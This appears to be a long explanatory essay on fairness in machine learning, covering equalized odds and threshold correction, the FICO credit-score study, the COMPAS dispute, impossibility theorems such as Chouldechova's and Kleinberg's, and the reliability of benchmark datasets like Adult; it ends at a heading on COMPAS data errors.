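The correction method leaves the original program alone. It takes the program's prediction Ŷ and the person's group A, and produces a new decision using nothing else except random chance. Hardt and colleagues call the result a derived predictor. For each group, there are only two numbers to choose: the probability p of keeping a positive prediction, and the probability q of turning a negative prediction into a positive one. The group's new error rates are

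new true positive rate = p × (old true positive rate) + q × (1 − old true positive rate)

new false positive rate = p × (old false positive rate) + q × (1 − old false positive rate).

The possible results can be plotted on a graph with the false positive rate on the horizontal axis and the true positive rate on the vertical axis. Refusing everyone gives the point (0, 0), and approving everyone gives (1, 1). Keeping every prediction gives the program's original point, and reversing every prediction gives a fourth. These four points are the corners of a polygon, and the lender can reach any point in it, but none outside, by varying p and q. Each group has its own polygon. Equalized odds requires every group to be at the same point, so the lender must choose a point where all the polygons overlap.

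The lender decides how much each kind of error costs, then chooses the point in the overlap with the lowest expected cost. This cost is a weighted sum of the error rates, which are weighted sums of the p's and q's. The problem is therefore a linear programme, meaning that both its goal and its constraints are linear. With two groups there are four unknowns, so a computer can solve it almost instantly.

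For example, suppose a program has these error rates:

| | Group 0 | Group 1 |
|---|---|---|
| True positive rate | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| False positive rate | 0.2 | 0.3 |

Suppose also that half of each group would repay and that both kinds of error cost the same. The lender then does best by making the true positive rate minus the false positive rate as large as possible. In Group 1, the largest difference it can achieve is 0.6 − 0.3 = 0.3, by leaving the predictions unchanged. Group 0's polygon also contains that point, so it is the best one the groups have in common. Group 0 reaches it with p = 0.7 and q = 0.2:

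0.7 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.6 (true positive rate)

0.7 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.3 (false positive rate).

The program now satisfies equalized odds, but nobody in Group 1 has received a better decision. Group 1's overall error rate is still 35%, while Group 0's has risen from 20% to 35% because the lender randomly refuses three in ten of the people in Group 0 whom it would otherwise have approved.

Equality of opportunity leads to fewer errors in this example. The lender could keep 75% of Group 0's positive predictions and all its negative ones, which gives that group a true positive rate of 0.6, a false positive rate of 0.15 and an error rate of 27.5%. Alternatively, it could leave Group 0 alone and approve half of the people it would have refused in Group 1, which raises that group's true positive rate to 0.8 but its false positive rate to 0.65. If the groups are the same size, both solutions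 produce the same number of errors, and no other solution produces fewer. The linear programme therefore ranks them equally, although they affect applicants very differently.

### Correcting scores

Lenders usually have a score for each applicant and approve everyone above some threshold. Lowering the threshold raises both the true positive rate and the false positive rate. Plotting the two rates for every possible threshold gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. A higher curve means the score better separates people who will repay from people who won't.

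To satisfy equality of opportunity, the lender picks a threshold for each group so that the true positive rates match. The groups' points then lie on the same horizontal line on the graph, and the lender doesn't need a lottery.

Equalized odds is harder to achieve because every group must be at the same point, and the groups' curves may cross only at the ends, where the lender approves everyone or no one. Hardt and colleagues solved this by giving a group two thresholds. The lender approves everyone above the higher one, refuses everyone below the lower one, and decides at random for people in between. This randomness lets the lender reach points under the group's curve as well as on it. Every group can reach the points that lie under all the curves, so the group with the lowest curve limits how well the lender can do for everybody.

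A natural worry is that adjusting a finished score works less well than building fairness into the training. Hardt and colleagues proved that nothing is lost if the score is ideal, meaning that it equals the true probability of repayment given everything the lender knows about the person, including their group. If the score is only close to ideal, then

extra expected cost ≤ 2√2 × d,

where each error costs at most 1. To find d, you compare the share of people above a threshold under the actual score with the share under the ideal one, separately for each group and outcome, and take the largest difference at any threshold. If d is 0.01, the extra cost is at most about 0.028. This is reassuring only if you have reason to think that your score is nearly ideal, and nobody can observe the ideal score directly.

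Hundreds of later papers claimed to improve on the method. In *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, Cruz and Hardt (2023) tested some of these papers' methods by training 11,000 models, mostly on data from a large US census survey. They found that adjusting the thresholds of the most accurate model matched or beat every other method they tried, at every level of inequality in error rates. Zemel and colleagues' 2013 method could make error rates nearly equal but lost a lot of accuracy, though they had designed it for demographic parity.

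Cruz and Hardt attributed the earlier claims of improvement to unequal comparisons. Some rival methods started from a better underlying model. Others made the error rates only roughly equal, while the 2016 method had to make them exactly equal. Hardt was evaluating his own method, but the experiment was very large and the software is public. The results cover only tabular data. Cruz and Hardt acknowledged that other researchers had constructed cases in which adjusting a finished score is not optimal, but did not find such cases in the real data they used.

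### The credit-score study

Hardt and colleagues illustrated their definitions with FICO scores, which many American lenders use to judge creditworthiness. They took the data from the Federal Reserve's *Report to the Congress on Credit Scoring* (2007). Credit records don't include race, so the Federal Reserve had built the first database to combine a large national sample of credit records with demographic information from the Social Security Administration.

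The credit agency TransUnion supplied the sample, which covers 301,536 people and their credit records as of June 2003. The scores come from TransUnion's TransRisk model. Hardt and colleagues refer to 301,536 scores, but according to the Federal Reserve, about 20% of the people had no score, mainly because they had too few active accounts.

The information on race is also imperfect. Before 1981, people applying for a Social Security card could describe themselves only as white, black or other. The Federal Reserve used a statistical model to estimate which of these earlier applicants would have chosen a newer category, such as Hispanic or Asian. Hardt and colleagues used four groups: Asian, white, Hispanic and black.

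Hardt and colleagues counted someone as defaulting if they were at least 90 days late on any account during the next 18 to 24 months. Lenders commonly required a score of 620 for their best rates, which corresponded to an 18% default rate by this definition. The chance of defaulting on a single new loan was only about 2%. Hardt and colleagues chose the broader definition because it shows the differences between the fairness criteria more clearly, so their results are better as an illustration than as a forecast for a real lender.

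"Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning" used the example of a lender that breaks even on borrowers with an 82% chance of not defaulting. Approving a borrower who would default therefore costs the lender 82/18, or about 4.6, times as much as refusing one who wouldn't. The paper then calculated the most profitable thresholds under five policies.

| Policy | How the lender sets thresholds | Share of maximum profit |
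|---|---|---|
| Maximum profit | Separately for each group, with no fairness condition | 100% |
| Race-blind | One threshold for everyone | 99.3% |
| Equality of opportunity | Approves the same share of non-defaulters in each group | 92.8% |
| Equalized odds | Approves the same share of non-defaulters, and the same share of defaulters, in each group | 80.2% |
| Demographic parity | Approves the same share of each group | 69.8% |

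Under the maximum-profit and race-blind policies, black people who would not default had a much harder time getting loans than other non-defaulters. Under demographic parity, they had an easier time than the others. Equality of opportunity set thresholds between these extremes and cost the lender less than a quarter as much as demographic parity.

Equalized odds was expensive for the lender because the scores predicted default more accurately for white people than for any other group, and the lender could not benefit from that extra accuracy. Equalized odds also made the lender more cautious, so loans were slightly harder to get for non-defaulters in every group.

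The Daily Herald reported that the Federal Reserve had concluded from the same data that credit-score models were not biased against any demographic group. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the results above, because "biased" can mean different things. In the first section's example, a given score meant the same chance of repayment in both groups, but the lender still refused reliable borrowers from one group more often.

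### Does the method encourage lenders to collect better data?

Hardt and colleagues argued that their method shifts the burden of poor predictions from disadvantaged groups to the decision maker, who can respond by making better predictions. A lender that only wants profit may decide that a small group isn't worth the effort to understand, and so refuse many good borrowers. If the lender has to satisfy equalized odds, its poor predictions for that group also limit how much it can earn from everyone else.

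The worked example supports this. Suppose Group 1 makes up a tenth of applicants, and the lender can pay for data that would make its predictions for Group 1 as good as those for Group 0. Without a fairness rule, the data would reduce the lender's overall error rate from 21.5% to 20%. Under equalized odds, it would fall from 35% to 20%, a benefit ten times as large.

However, the same rule removes the incentive to improve predictions for Group 0. The lender already cannot make full use of those predictions, so improving them would not help it until Group 1's predictions improved too. Equality of opportunity preserves more of this incentive, since the lender can still use better predictions to avoid defaulters in Group 0.

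Equalized odds can hurt borrowers as well as the lender. In the worked example, it reduces Group 0's true positive rate from 0.8 to 0.6, so 20 of every 100 reliable borrowers in that group lose their loans. A lender might also respond by making fewer loans. The credit-score study doesn't show how lenders would behave, because it calculates profits from a fixed set of scores. The argument about incentives is plausible, but it depends on somebody enforcing the rule and on better data being available at a reasonable price.

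### Biased outcomes, group membership and worse predictions

Both definitions rely on the recorded outcome Y being correct. Suppose an employer uses managers' ratings of past workers as Y. Two groups each had 100 good workers, but prejudiced managers rated all 100 as good in one group and only 60 in the other. A program that predicted these ratings perfectly would satisfy equalized odds, as any perfect predictor does, but it would also reproduce the managers' prejudice in full.

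Hardt and colleagues recognised this problem and advised people to examine how the outcome is defined and measured. They noted that ordinary supervised learning also needs reliable outcomes. But a fairness test that relies on biased records can also make a biased program look as if someone has checked it and found it fair.

Setting the thresholds takes only overall statistics, but the lender must also know each applicant's group to apply the right one. *Credit Scoring and Its Effects on the Availability and Affordability of Credit*, an account of the Federal Reserve's study, points out that U.S. federal law generally prohibits collecting this information on applications for credit other than mortgages. Many lenders therefore could not have used the correction in the credit-score study. Even where the correction is legal, some people will object that holding members of different groups to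 different thresholds is itself unequal treatment.

Finally, the method can achieve equality by making decisions worse for one group without making them better for another, as the worked example showed. Philosophers call this the levelling-down objection to equality. *A Moral Framework for Understanding of Fair ML* (Heidari, Loi and colleagues, 2018) describes an alternative that some egalitarians prefer, which allows inequality whenever it makes the worst-off group better off. Hardt and colleagues partly addressed the objection by recommending the correction only when the decision maker can no longer invest in better features or more data.

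### Comparison with equality of opportunity in philosophy

The paper's title echoes a 2016 White House report, which Hardt and colleagues quote as calling for "equal opportunity by design" in areas such as credit scoring. Philosophers had debated equality of opportunity for decades, and most meant something broader than equal true positive rates.

Heidari and colleagues described several versions of equality of opportunity. One, formal equality of opportunity, requires employers to choose people by their relevant qualifications and to ignore characteristics such as race and sex. Employers can meet this requirement even if prejudice kept some people from getting the qualifications. In machine learning, it amounts to deleting the protected attribute, an approach that Hardt and colleagues rejected at the start of their paper.

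John Rawls's version is more demanding. It requires people with the same talent and the same willingness to use it to have the same prospects, whatever their background. Luck egalitarians go further, because they think a person's background can also affect how much effort they make. On one such account, the right comparison is between people's ranks within their own groups. Heidari and colleagues give an example in which Alice has five years of education, Anna three, Bob five and Ben seven. Rawls's version would give Alice the same job prospects as Bob, because both have five years of education. The luck egalitarian version would give her the same prospects as Ben, because each is the more educated of the two people of their sex.

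Heidari and colleagues proved that equalized odds is equivalent to a mathematical version of Rawls's principle if you assume that everyone with the same recorded outcome is equally deserving. Demographic parity also fits the principle if you assume that everyone is equally deserving. The choice between the two definitions therefore depends partly on a moral judgement about what people can fairly be held responsible for. For loans, equalized odds treats everyone who would default alike, whether they would default because of reckless spending or because discrimination had kept them in badly paid work. *Fairness as Equality of Opportunity* (2021) warns that expressing fairness in mathematics can hide such moral commitments from the people who build the systems.

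Hardt later co-wrote a textbook with Solon Barocas and Arvind Narayanan. Its chapter *Relative notions of fairness* places views of equality of opportunity on a scale, from a narrow view that decision makers should treat people similarly if they are similar now, to a broad view that society should give people of similar ability and ambition the chance to achieve similar outcomes. The 2016 definition is closer to the narrow view because it takes people's likelihood of repaying as given. It goes a little further because it can require a lender to lower the threshold for a group whose reliable borrowers are hard to identify. But it doesn't address why fewer people in one group can afford to repay, and a lender could fully satisfy it while that gap stayed the same.

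## Why can a risk score not be fair by every measure at once?

The lender's scores in the first section were calibrated but had unequal error rates. A risk score that American courts use turned out to have the same two properties, and a public dispute about it in 2016 led several groups of researchers to ask whether any score could be calibrated and also have equal error rates. They proved that none can, except in special cases.

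### The COMPAS dispute

COMPAS, short for Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions, is a commercial program that estimates how likely a defendant is to commit another crime. Its developer, Northpointe, derived the scores from 137 questions, such as whether a parent had ever gone to prison. None of the questions was about race. Scores of 1 to 4 mean low risk, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high. Broward County, Florida, used the scores mainly to decide whether to release people before trial, and judges in some states saw them at sentencing.

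Angwin, Larson and colleagues (2016), in *Machine Bias*, reported for the news organisation ProPublica that COMPAS was biased against black defendants. They obtained scores from Broward County for 2013 and 2014 and checked whether police arrested those people again within two years. The counts below come from ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*. "Higher risk" combines medium and high scores, and "reoffended" means a new arrest, which is not quite the same as a new crime.

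| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Higher risk, reoffended (true positives) | 1,369 | 505 |
| Higher risk, did not reoffend (false positives) | 805 | 349 |
| Low risk, reoffended (false negatives) | 532 | 461 |
| Low risk, did not reoffend (true negatives) | 990 | 1,139 |
| Base rate (share who reoffended) | 51% | 39% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |
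| Positive predictive value | 63% | 59% |

A positive prediction is bad for a defendant, though it was good for a loan applicant. The false negative rate is the share of reoffenders whom the program rates as low risk, which equals one minus the true positive rate. The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of people with a higher-risk rating who reoffend.

ProPublica based its case on two error rates. Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to be rated higher risk, while white defendants who did reoffend were more likely than Black ones to be rated low risk. Northpointe replied that the score was equally predictive for both groups, since about 60% of the people it rated higher risk in each group reoffended. According to ProPublica, the company considered unequal error rates a natural result of applying an unbiased score to groups whose scores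 are distributed differently. *Response to ProPublica*, which the company published under its later name, equivant, "unequivocally rejects" the conclusion of racial bias.

Both sides used the same counts but divided them by different totals. Dividing the 805 black false positives by the 1,795 black defendants who did not reoffend gives ProPublica's 45%. Dividing them by the 2,174 black defendants rated higher-risk gives 37%. The corresponding figures for white defendants are 23% and 41%, so black defendants do much worse on the first measure and slightly better on the second. The two measures are easy to confuse. ProPublica itself, in its reply to Northpointe, described the 45% as a share of black defendants with higher-risk ratings.

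A judge who sees the score wants to know whether the defendant will reoffend, while a defendant who won't reoffend wants to know the chance of getting a high-risk score anyway. The statistician Andrew Gelman told ProPublica that the system might therefore be unbiased from the sentencer's perspective but biased from the defendant's.

Northpointe also objected to combining medium and high scores. ProPublica's *Technical Response to Northpointe* answered that, according to the company's own guide, supervision agencies were more interested in medium and high scores than in low ones. Counting only high scores would have increased the disparity, since black non-reoffenders were three times as likely as white ones to receive a high score.

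ProPublica also argued that black defendants were 45% more likely to get a higher-risk rating even after adjusting for age, sex, prior crimes and later reoffending. This is weak evidence that the formula treated race itself as a risk factor, because the scores also depended on things the adjustment left out, such as employment and family history, and these could account for the gap. Some people would consider it unfair to use those things too.

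### Chouldechova's identity

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, used one equation to explain how both sides could be right about the numbers:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR).

FPR and FNR are the false positive and false negative rates, and p is the base rate. The equation holds for any yes-or-no prediction, as long as no denominator is zero. In a group of N people, the program correctly flags N × p × (1 − FNR) and wrongly flags N × (1 − p) × FPR. By the definition of PPV, there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong flags for every correct one, so the number of wrong flags is also N × p × (1 − FNR) × (1 − PPV)/PPV. Setting the two counts equal and dividing by N × (1 − p) gives the equation.

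Chouldechova calls equal PPVs "predictive parity". If two groups have the same PPV and the same FNR but different base rates, the first term on the right differs between them, so their FPRs must differ too. Suppose that PPV is 0.6 and FNR is 0.4 in two groups of 1,000 people:

| | Base rate 0.5 | Base rate 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffenders | 500 | 300 |
| Reoffenders the program flags | 300 | 180 |
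| Non-reoffenders the program flags | 200 | 120 |
| All non-reoffenders | 500 | 700 |
| False positive rate | 0.40 | 0.17 |

The program could reduce the first group's false positive rate to 0.17 without changing PPV, but only by missing 74% of that group's reoffenders. It could not raise the second group's false positive rate to 0.40, because it would then flag 280 non-reoffenders and would have to flag 420 reoffenders to keep PPV at 0.6, but the group has only 300.

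The same equation shows how much of the COMPAS gap comes from base rates. If the score had had the same PPV and FNR for white defendants as for black defendants, the white false positive rate would have been 27%, a little higher than the actual 23% but still far below the 45% for black defendants. The base rates are too high because of a data-processing error by ProPublica, but *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (Barenstein, 2019) found that the error had little effect on the false positive and false negative rates.

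Calibration applies to each score separately, rather than to everyone above a cut-off as predictive parity does. COMPAS scores are not probabilities, so the closest equivalent of calibration is that defendants with the same score should reoffend at the same rate in both groups. Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2016), in *A computer program used for bail and sentencing decisions was labeled biased*, found that this was approximately true. For example, 60% of white defendants and 61% of black defendants with a score of 7 reoffended.

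They also explained the direction of the gap. If people in the same risk category, low or higher, reoffend at the same rate whatever their race, then the group with the higher overall reoffending rate must have a larger share of its members in the higher-risk category. It must also have a larger share of its non-reoffenders there.

### The theorem

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores that are probabilities, without needing a cut-off. They considered three conditions:

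1. Calibration within groups, as defined in the first section.
2. Balance for the negative class: people who don't have the outcome get the same average score in each group.
3. Balance for the positive class: people who do have the outcome get the same average score in each group.

For scores, the two balance conditions are the equivalent of equalized odds. Kleinberg and colleagues proved that a score can meet all three conditions only if the groups have equal base rates or the available information allows perfect prediction.

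The idea of the proof is quite simple. In a calibrated score, ten people with a score of 0.3 include three who have the outcome, and their scores also add up to three. Adding up every score in a group therefore gives the number of people in the group who have the outcome. Let x be the average score of people without the outcome and y the average score of people with it. Dividing by the size of the group gives

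(1 − p)x + py = p.

For a given base rate p, this equation describes a line on a graph of x and y. The balance conditions require both groups to have the same x and the same y, so they must share a point that lies on both lines. If the base rates differ, the lines cross only at x = 0 and y = 1, where everyone without the outcome has a score of 0 and everyone with it has a score of 1. If the base rates are equal, the lines coincide and there is no conflict.

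You can check this with the lender from the first section. In Group 1, the average score is 0.70 for people who would repay and 0.45 for people who would default. In Group 2, the averages are 0.62 and 0.38. Both pairs satisfy the equation, with base rates of 0.6 and 0.5, but people who would repay score lower on average in Group 2.

The theorem applies whether a program, a human judge or anything else produces the scores. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that all three conditions can nearly hold only if base rates are nearly equal or prediction is nearly perfect. Their example is a test for carriers of a disease that is more common in women than in men. Unless the test is perfect, either its estimates are systematically too high or too low for one sex, or the average score for carriers or for non-carriers differs between the sexes.

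When groups have equal base rates, giving everyone that rate as their score meets all three conditions, but it doesn't distinguish between people. A more useful score that meets them may not exist, and Kleinberg and colleagues proved that finding out whether one does is computationally hard (NP-complete) if everyone with the same record must get the same score.

### Calibration with one equal error rate

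Kleinberg and colleagues left open whether a calibrated score could meet just one of the balance conditions, which might be enough when one kind of error matters much more than the other. Two of them then worked on *On Fairness and Calibration* (Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues, 2017), which appeared in the main track of NIPS. It found that calibration is compatible with any one of three conditions: equal false positive rates, equal false negative rates or an equal weighted sum of the two. Meeting a second such condition as well is impossible unless prediction is perfect.

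They adapted the error rates to scores. The generalised false positive rate is the average score of people without the outcome, and the generalised false negative rate is one minus the average score of people with it. In a calibrated score,

generalised FNR = (1 − p)/p × generalised FPR.

The two rates therefore rise and fall together within a group. Suppose that nobody can improve the predictions for the group with the higher error rate. The only way to equalise that rate is then to make predictions worse for the other group. Pleiss and colleagues did this by withholding information. They chose a random share α of the better-predicted group and replaced each chosen person's score with the group's base rate, which keeps the scores calibrated. The share they need is

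α = (other group's error rate − current error rate) / (error rate if everyone gets the base rate − current error rate).

In the lender example, the generalised false negative rate is 0.30 in Group 1 and 0.38 in Group 2. If everyone in Group 1 had a score of 0.6, the group's rate would be 0.40. So α is (0.38 − 0.30)/(0.40 − 0.30), or 0.8, and the lender has to ignore everything it knows about 80% of Group 1. This makes the generalised false negative rates equal, but it raises Group 1's generalised false positive rate from 0.45 to 0.57, while Group 2's stays at 0.38. The gap in false positive rates grows from 7 percentage points to 19.

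Pleiss and colleagues proved that, given the same starting predictions, no other calibrated method can equalise the chosen rate with fewer errors than theirs. They were unhappy with their solution because, like some of the corrections in the previous section, it helps nobody in the worse-off group, and because it makes important decisions about individuals depend on chance.

The paper tested the method on three datasets. In predicting whether people earned over $50,000, the method equalised false negative rates between men and women but widened the gap in false positive rates. In predicting heart conditions, the paper counted a false negative as three times as bad as a false positive. The two age groups already had similar total weighted error, so little had to change.

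For COMPAS, it was impossible to equalise false positive rates between black and white defendants while keeping the scores calibrated. Even if every white defendant had received the white base rate as a score, white non-reoffenders would still have had a lower average score than black non-reoffenders. Pleiss and colleagues suggested that choosing one goal may be better than settling for a relaxed version of both. They thought the most meaningful improvement would come from more data or better features.

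### Is this a real dilemma?

Everyone in this debate accepts the mathematics, but they disagree about whether a score that fails one of the conditions is unfair. If fairness requires both calibration and equal error rates, almost anyone who predicts outcomes for groups with different base rates will be unfair whatever they do.

Robert Long rejects the dilemma in *Fairness in Machine Learning*, a 2020 philosophy paper with the same main title as the survey mentioned in the first section. He argues that equal false positive rates are neither necessary nor sufficient for a fair procedure. The philosopher Brian Hedden reached a similar conclusion using an example about coins. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute describes the example in an article on a reply to Hedden.

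The lender's numbers can be used in a simple version of the coin argument. Suppose two rooms each hold 100 people, and each person has a coin marked with its true chance of landing heads. In the first room, 60 coins have a chance of 0.8 and 40 have a chance of 0.3. In the second, 40 have a chance of 0.8 and 60 have a chance of 0.3. A program predicts heads for every coin marked 0.8. It makes the best possible predictions and ignores which room people are in, so it's hard to see whom it treats unfairly. Yet its false positive rate is, on average, 30% in the first room and 16% in the second.

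This is a strong argument against treating unequal error rates as proof of unfairness. But courts have only estimates of people's true probabilities, which may be less accurate for one group, and arrest records that may reflect heavier policing of black neighbourhoods, as Corbett-Davies and colleagues noted. The reply to Hedden argues that his example doesn't apply to most of today's automated decision systems, and that the criteria he rejects are still relevant to them and may be necessary for some.

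Calibration has critics too. In *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias*, Lippert-Rasmussen argues that we don't usually consider a lack of calibration unfair bias in ordinary decisions such as hiring, and that it's hard to see why algorithms should be different. Calibration is also not enough for fairness. A court could assign every defendant their group's base rate, and the scores would be perfectly calibrated even though they ignored all differences between defendants within each group.

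Nathan Srebro, a co-author of the equality-of-opportunity paper, told ProPublica that predictive parity "actually corresponds to 'optimal discrimination'", because one group bears the consequences of the program's uncertainty. Chouldechova showed that reinterpreting the COMPAS scores could make the error rates equal. ProPublica's *Bias in Criminal Risk Scores Is Mathematically Inevitable, Researchers Say* reported that this left PPV at 59% for white defendants but raised it from 63% to 69% for black defendants. A higher-risk rating would then mean different things for the two groups.

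Corbett-Davies and colleagues would keep the score's meaning and change what happens to people with high scores. They suggested that courts could replace money bail with something like electronic monitoring, so that nobody goes to jail unnecessarily. Chouldechova's analysis shows why this could help. If a higher-risk rating adds a fixed penalty, the average difference in penalty between black and white non-reoffenders is that penalty multiplied by the gap in false positive rates. With the COMPAS figures, if the penalty were an extra 100 days in jail, black non-reoffenders would spend about 21 more days there on average than white ones. A smaller penalty reduces the harm in proportion, and a rating that leads to help could even benefit the people who receive it.

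The conflict may also matter less in practice if small differences are acceptable. Bell, Bynum and Drushchak (2023), in *The Possibility of Fairness*, showed that many models can satisfy seemingly incompatible fairness conditions if those conditions are relaxed slightly. Chouldechova's equation shows when this is likely to work. Suppose one group has a base rate of 0.5, a PPV of 0.6, an FNR of 0.4 and an FPR of 0.40. If another group has a base rate of 0.45, a PPV of 0.57 and an FNR of 0.37, its FPR is about 0.39, and none of the three measures differs by more than three percentage points. But if the second group's base rate is 0.3, the same PPV and FNR give an FPR of only 0.20. Small concessions can resolve the conflict when base rates are close, but they help little when base rates differ as much as they did in Broward County.

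The theorem shows that someone has to decide which differences matter for a particular use, and that a company can't settle that question by pointing to the one test its product passes. I don't think the theorem shows that every risk score is unfair.

### A problem that other researchers could work on

Kleinberg told ProPublica how he and his colleagues first reacted to the dispute over its article on race and the courts: "We thought, can we fix it?" They downloaded ProPublica's public data, found that they couldn't, and proved mathematically why. According to ProPublica, four groups working independently had reached the same conclusion by the end of 2016.

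Later researchers changed one part of the problem to see whether the conflict remained. *On Fairness and Calibration* dropped one of the balance conditions. *The impossibility of “fairness”* (2017) sorted a wider range of statistics into three sets and showed that an imperfect predictor must fail at least two of the sets unless it always gives the same answer. Nielsen and Stewart (2024) weakened calibration instead of equalized odds, and found that a condition they call "Spanning" is compatible with equalized odds in nontrivial cases.

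This research continued into 2026. *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) shows that the impossibility results for yes-or-no outcomes don't automatically extend to predictions of quantities, and gives conditions under which they do. *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) considers every finite checklist of fairness criteria rather than one fixed combination, and recovers the earlier results as the checklist grows.

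The theorem gave researchers a precise problem with agreed definitions, public data and answers that others could check. A mathematician without expertise in criminal justice could make progress on it, and a reviewer could judge the proof without deciding whether COMPAS was racist. Some critics, however, think that formal criteria are the wrong way to approach fairness.

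## Which datasets did early fairness papers use, and how good were they?

Researchers tested many of the early fairness methods on a few public datasets, most often Adult, COMPAS and German Credit. Using the same data made papers easy to compare. But later audits found serious errors in some of the data, and showed that small choices in preparing it could change which method looked fairest. These problems weaken the experimental comparisons in papers from 2016 to 2018 but don't affect their theorems.

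### The four datasets

Fabris, Messina and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets*, surveyed 558 fairness articles that appeared at seven conferences and a range of workshops between 2014 and June 2021. The articles used more than 200 datasets, but over 100 of those appeared only once. These four were the most popular:

| | Adult | COMPAS | German Credit | Communities and Crime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
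| Articles using it | 118 | 81 | 35 | 26 |
| Size | 48,842 people | 7,214 defendants | 1,000 loans | 1,994 US communities |
| Date of the data | 1994 | 2013–2016 | 1973–1975 | 1990–1995 |
| Outcome to predict | Income above $50,000 | New arrest within two years | Borrower keeps to the contract | Violent crimes per 100,000 residents |
| Protected attributes | Sex, race, age | Race, sex, age | Age, foreign-worker status and, mistakenly, sex | Racial make-up of the community |

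The counts include papers from after 2018, but Adult was already common in the main tracks by then. *A survey on datasets for fairness-aware machine learning* (2021) lists Flavio Calmon and colleagues and Flavio Chierichetti and colleagues as users of Adult, and both groups had papers at NIPS 2017. It also lists Alekh Agarwal and colleagues, who had a paper at ICML 2018. The 2016 equality-of-opportunity paper was unusual because it used credit scores from the Federal Reserve instead.

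The Adult dataset comes from a US Census Bureau survey. Its page in the UCI Machine Learning Repository, a public collection of datasets, lists 14 features, including education, occupation and hours worked. In a typical experiment, a program predicts who earns more than $50,000 while giving men and women positive predictions at similar rates.

In fairness papers, "COMPAS" usually means the data ProPublica collected to investigate the risk score of that name. Researchers often use the defendants' criminal histories to train a new program that predicts arrests, and try to give it similar error rates for black and white defendants. With German Credit, the program predicts which borrowers of a bank in southern Germany will repay, and the groups compared might be younger and older applicants.

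Communities and Crime is different because each record describes a place. The UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Communities and Crime* (2009) page lists 122 features that might predict violent crime, such as median family income and the percentage of residents who are black. To divide the communities into two groups, a researcher has to choose a cut-off, such as a certain percentage of black residents. A program that satisfies a fairness condition on this data therefore treats groups of places alike, but it may not treat groups of people alike.

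### Why so many papers used the same data

Adult and German Credit were popular partly because earlier fairness papers had used them. Pedreschi and colleagues used German Credit in 2008. Toon Calders and colleagues used Adult in 2009, partly because it recorded sensitive attributes, and Zemel and colleagues made it more popular in 2013. Fabris and colleagues think the main merits of Adult, COMPAS and German Credit are that they come from real human processes, record protected attributes and have different base rates across groups. Using them also reassured readers that nobody had invented the data to suit the method.

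A shared dataset also makes a reviewer's job easier. Reducing unfairness usually lowers accuracy, so a paper can plot each method as a point, with accuracy on one axis and unfairness on the other. Many methods have a setting for how much weight to give fairness, and trying several values produces a curve. The reviewer can then see immediately whether one method is more accurate than another at every level of unfairness.

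Ding, Hardt and colleagues (2021), in *Retiring Adult*, provide a simple example. They trained a program to predict income from 2018 census data, then applied two corrections meant to achieve demographic parity:

| Method | Accuracy | Gap in positive predictions between white and black people |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 81.7% | 17.7 points |
| Zemel and colleagues' 2013 method | 78.7% | 16.6 points |
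| A separate threshold for each group | 79.2% | 0.3 points |

Separate thresholds beat the 2013 method on both measures. Choosing between separate thresholds and no correction is harder, because you have to decide how much accuracy the smaller gap is worth. But a reviewer can read the comparison, or ask for a missing competing method, without knowing anything about wages or discrimination law.

*It's COMPASlicated* (Bao, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) explains why researchers kept using these convenient datasets. Researchers sometimes have less than a week to run new experiments in response to reviews, so they choose free datasets that describe people and record their group. Once a well-known paper has used a dataset, later authors use it too so that they can compare results. Reviewers may also reject a paper that skips the usual benchmarks.

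*Beyond Incompatibility* (2022) illustrates the pressure to reuse datasets. It accepts Bao and colleagues' concerns about COMPAS but uses the data anyway, because it improves on an earlier method and needs to compare results with that method.

### Adult and the $50,000 threshold

Adult's documentation gives its source only as the "1994 Census database", which could mean several products. Ding and colleagues traced the data to a supplement to the Current Population Survey by matching Adult's columns, one at a time, against more than 400 candidate variables. Their reconstruction has 49,531 people and, unlike Adult, includes each person's actual income, so they could examine what would have happened if Adult's creators had chosen a different income threshold.

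The median income in 1994 was $26,000. An income of $50,000 was higher than 76% of people's, 88% of black people's and 89% of women's. A program could therefore be right about roughly 89% of women by predicting that none earned more than $50,000. A standard program trained on Adult was 85% accurate overall, 91.4% for black people and 92.7% for women. Accuracy alone could mislead readers into thinking that the program worked best for the groups most likely to face discrimination. When Ding and colleagues trained a program on their reconstruction, it recognised 58.0% of white high earners but only 46.5% of black ones.

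They then moved the threshold in steps from about $6,000 to $70,000 and tested three fairness methods at each one. Achieving demographic parity or equality of opportunity reduced accuracy considerably more with a threshold near $25,000 than with one near $50,000. The relationship between the two definitions also changed. When one of the methods enforced demographic parity, its violation of equality of opportunity grew steadily as the threshold rose. A researcher who used only Adult could easily have concluded that fairness requires little loss of accuracy, when that result was partly due to the dataset's arbitrary $50,000 threshold.

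Ding and colleagues built five replacement tasks from the American Community Survey, a much larger census survey that people are legally required to answer. The tasks are to predict income, employment, public health insurance, whether someone has moved in the past year and whether their commute takes more than 20 minutes. The national income dataset for 2018 has 1,664,500 records, about 34 times as many as Adult. The free software package folktables provides the data by state and year.

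In the new data, using separate thresholds to achieve demographic parity reduced accuracy by less than one percentage point in some states and by nearly five in others. A program that satisfied demographic parity in one state often violated it in another, although programs trained on 2014 data stayed about as fair through 2018. More data did not remove the disparities. The gap in true positive rates between white and black people was 11.5 percentage points in the 1994 reconstruction and 14.8 in the 2018 data.

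Adult also has smaller problems. About 7% of its records have missing values, people tend to under-report their income in surveys, and Fabris and colleagues see little social use in predicting whether someone earns more than $50,000. But its data were collected better than those of the other three datasets. Trained interviewers recorded the answers, people described themselves, and the original sample represented the US population.

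### Errors in the COMPAS data

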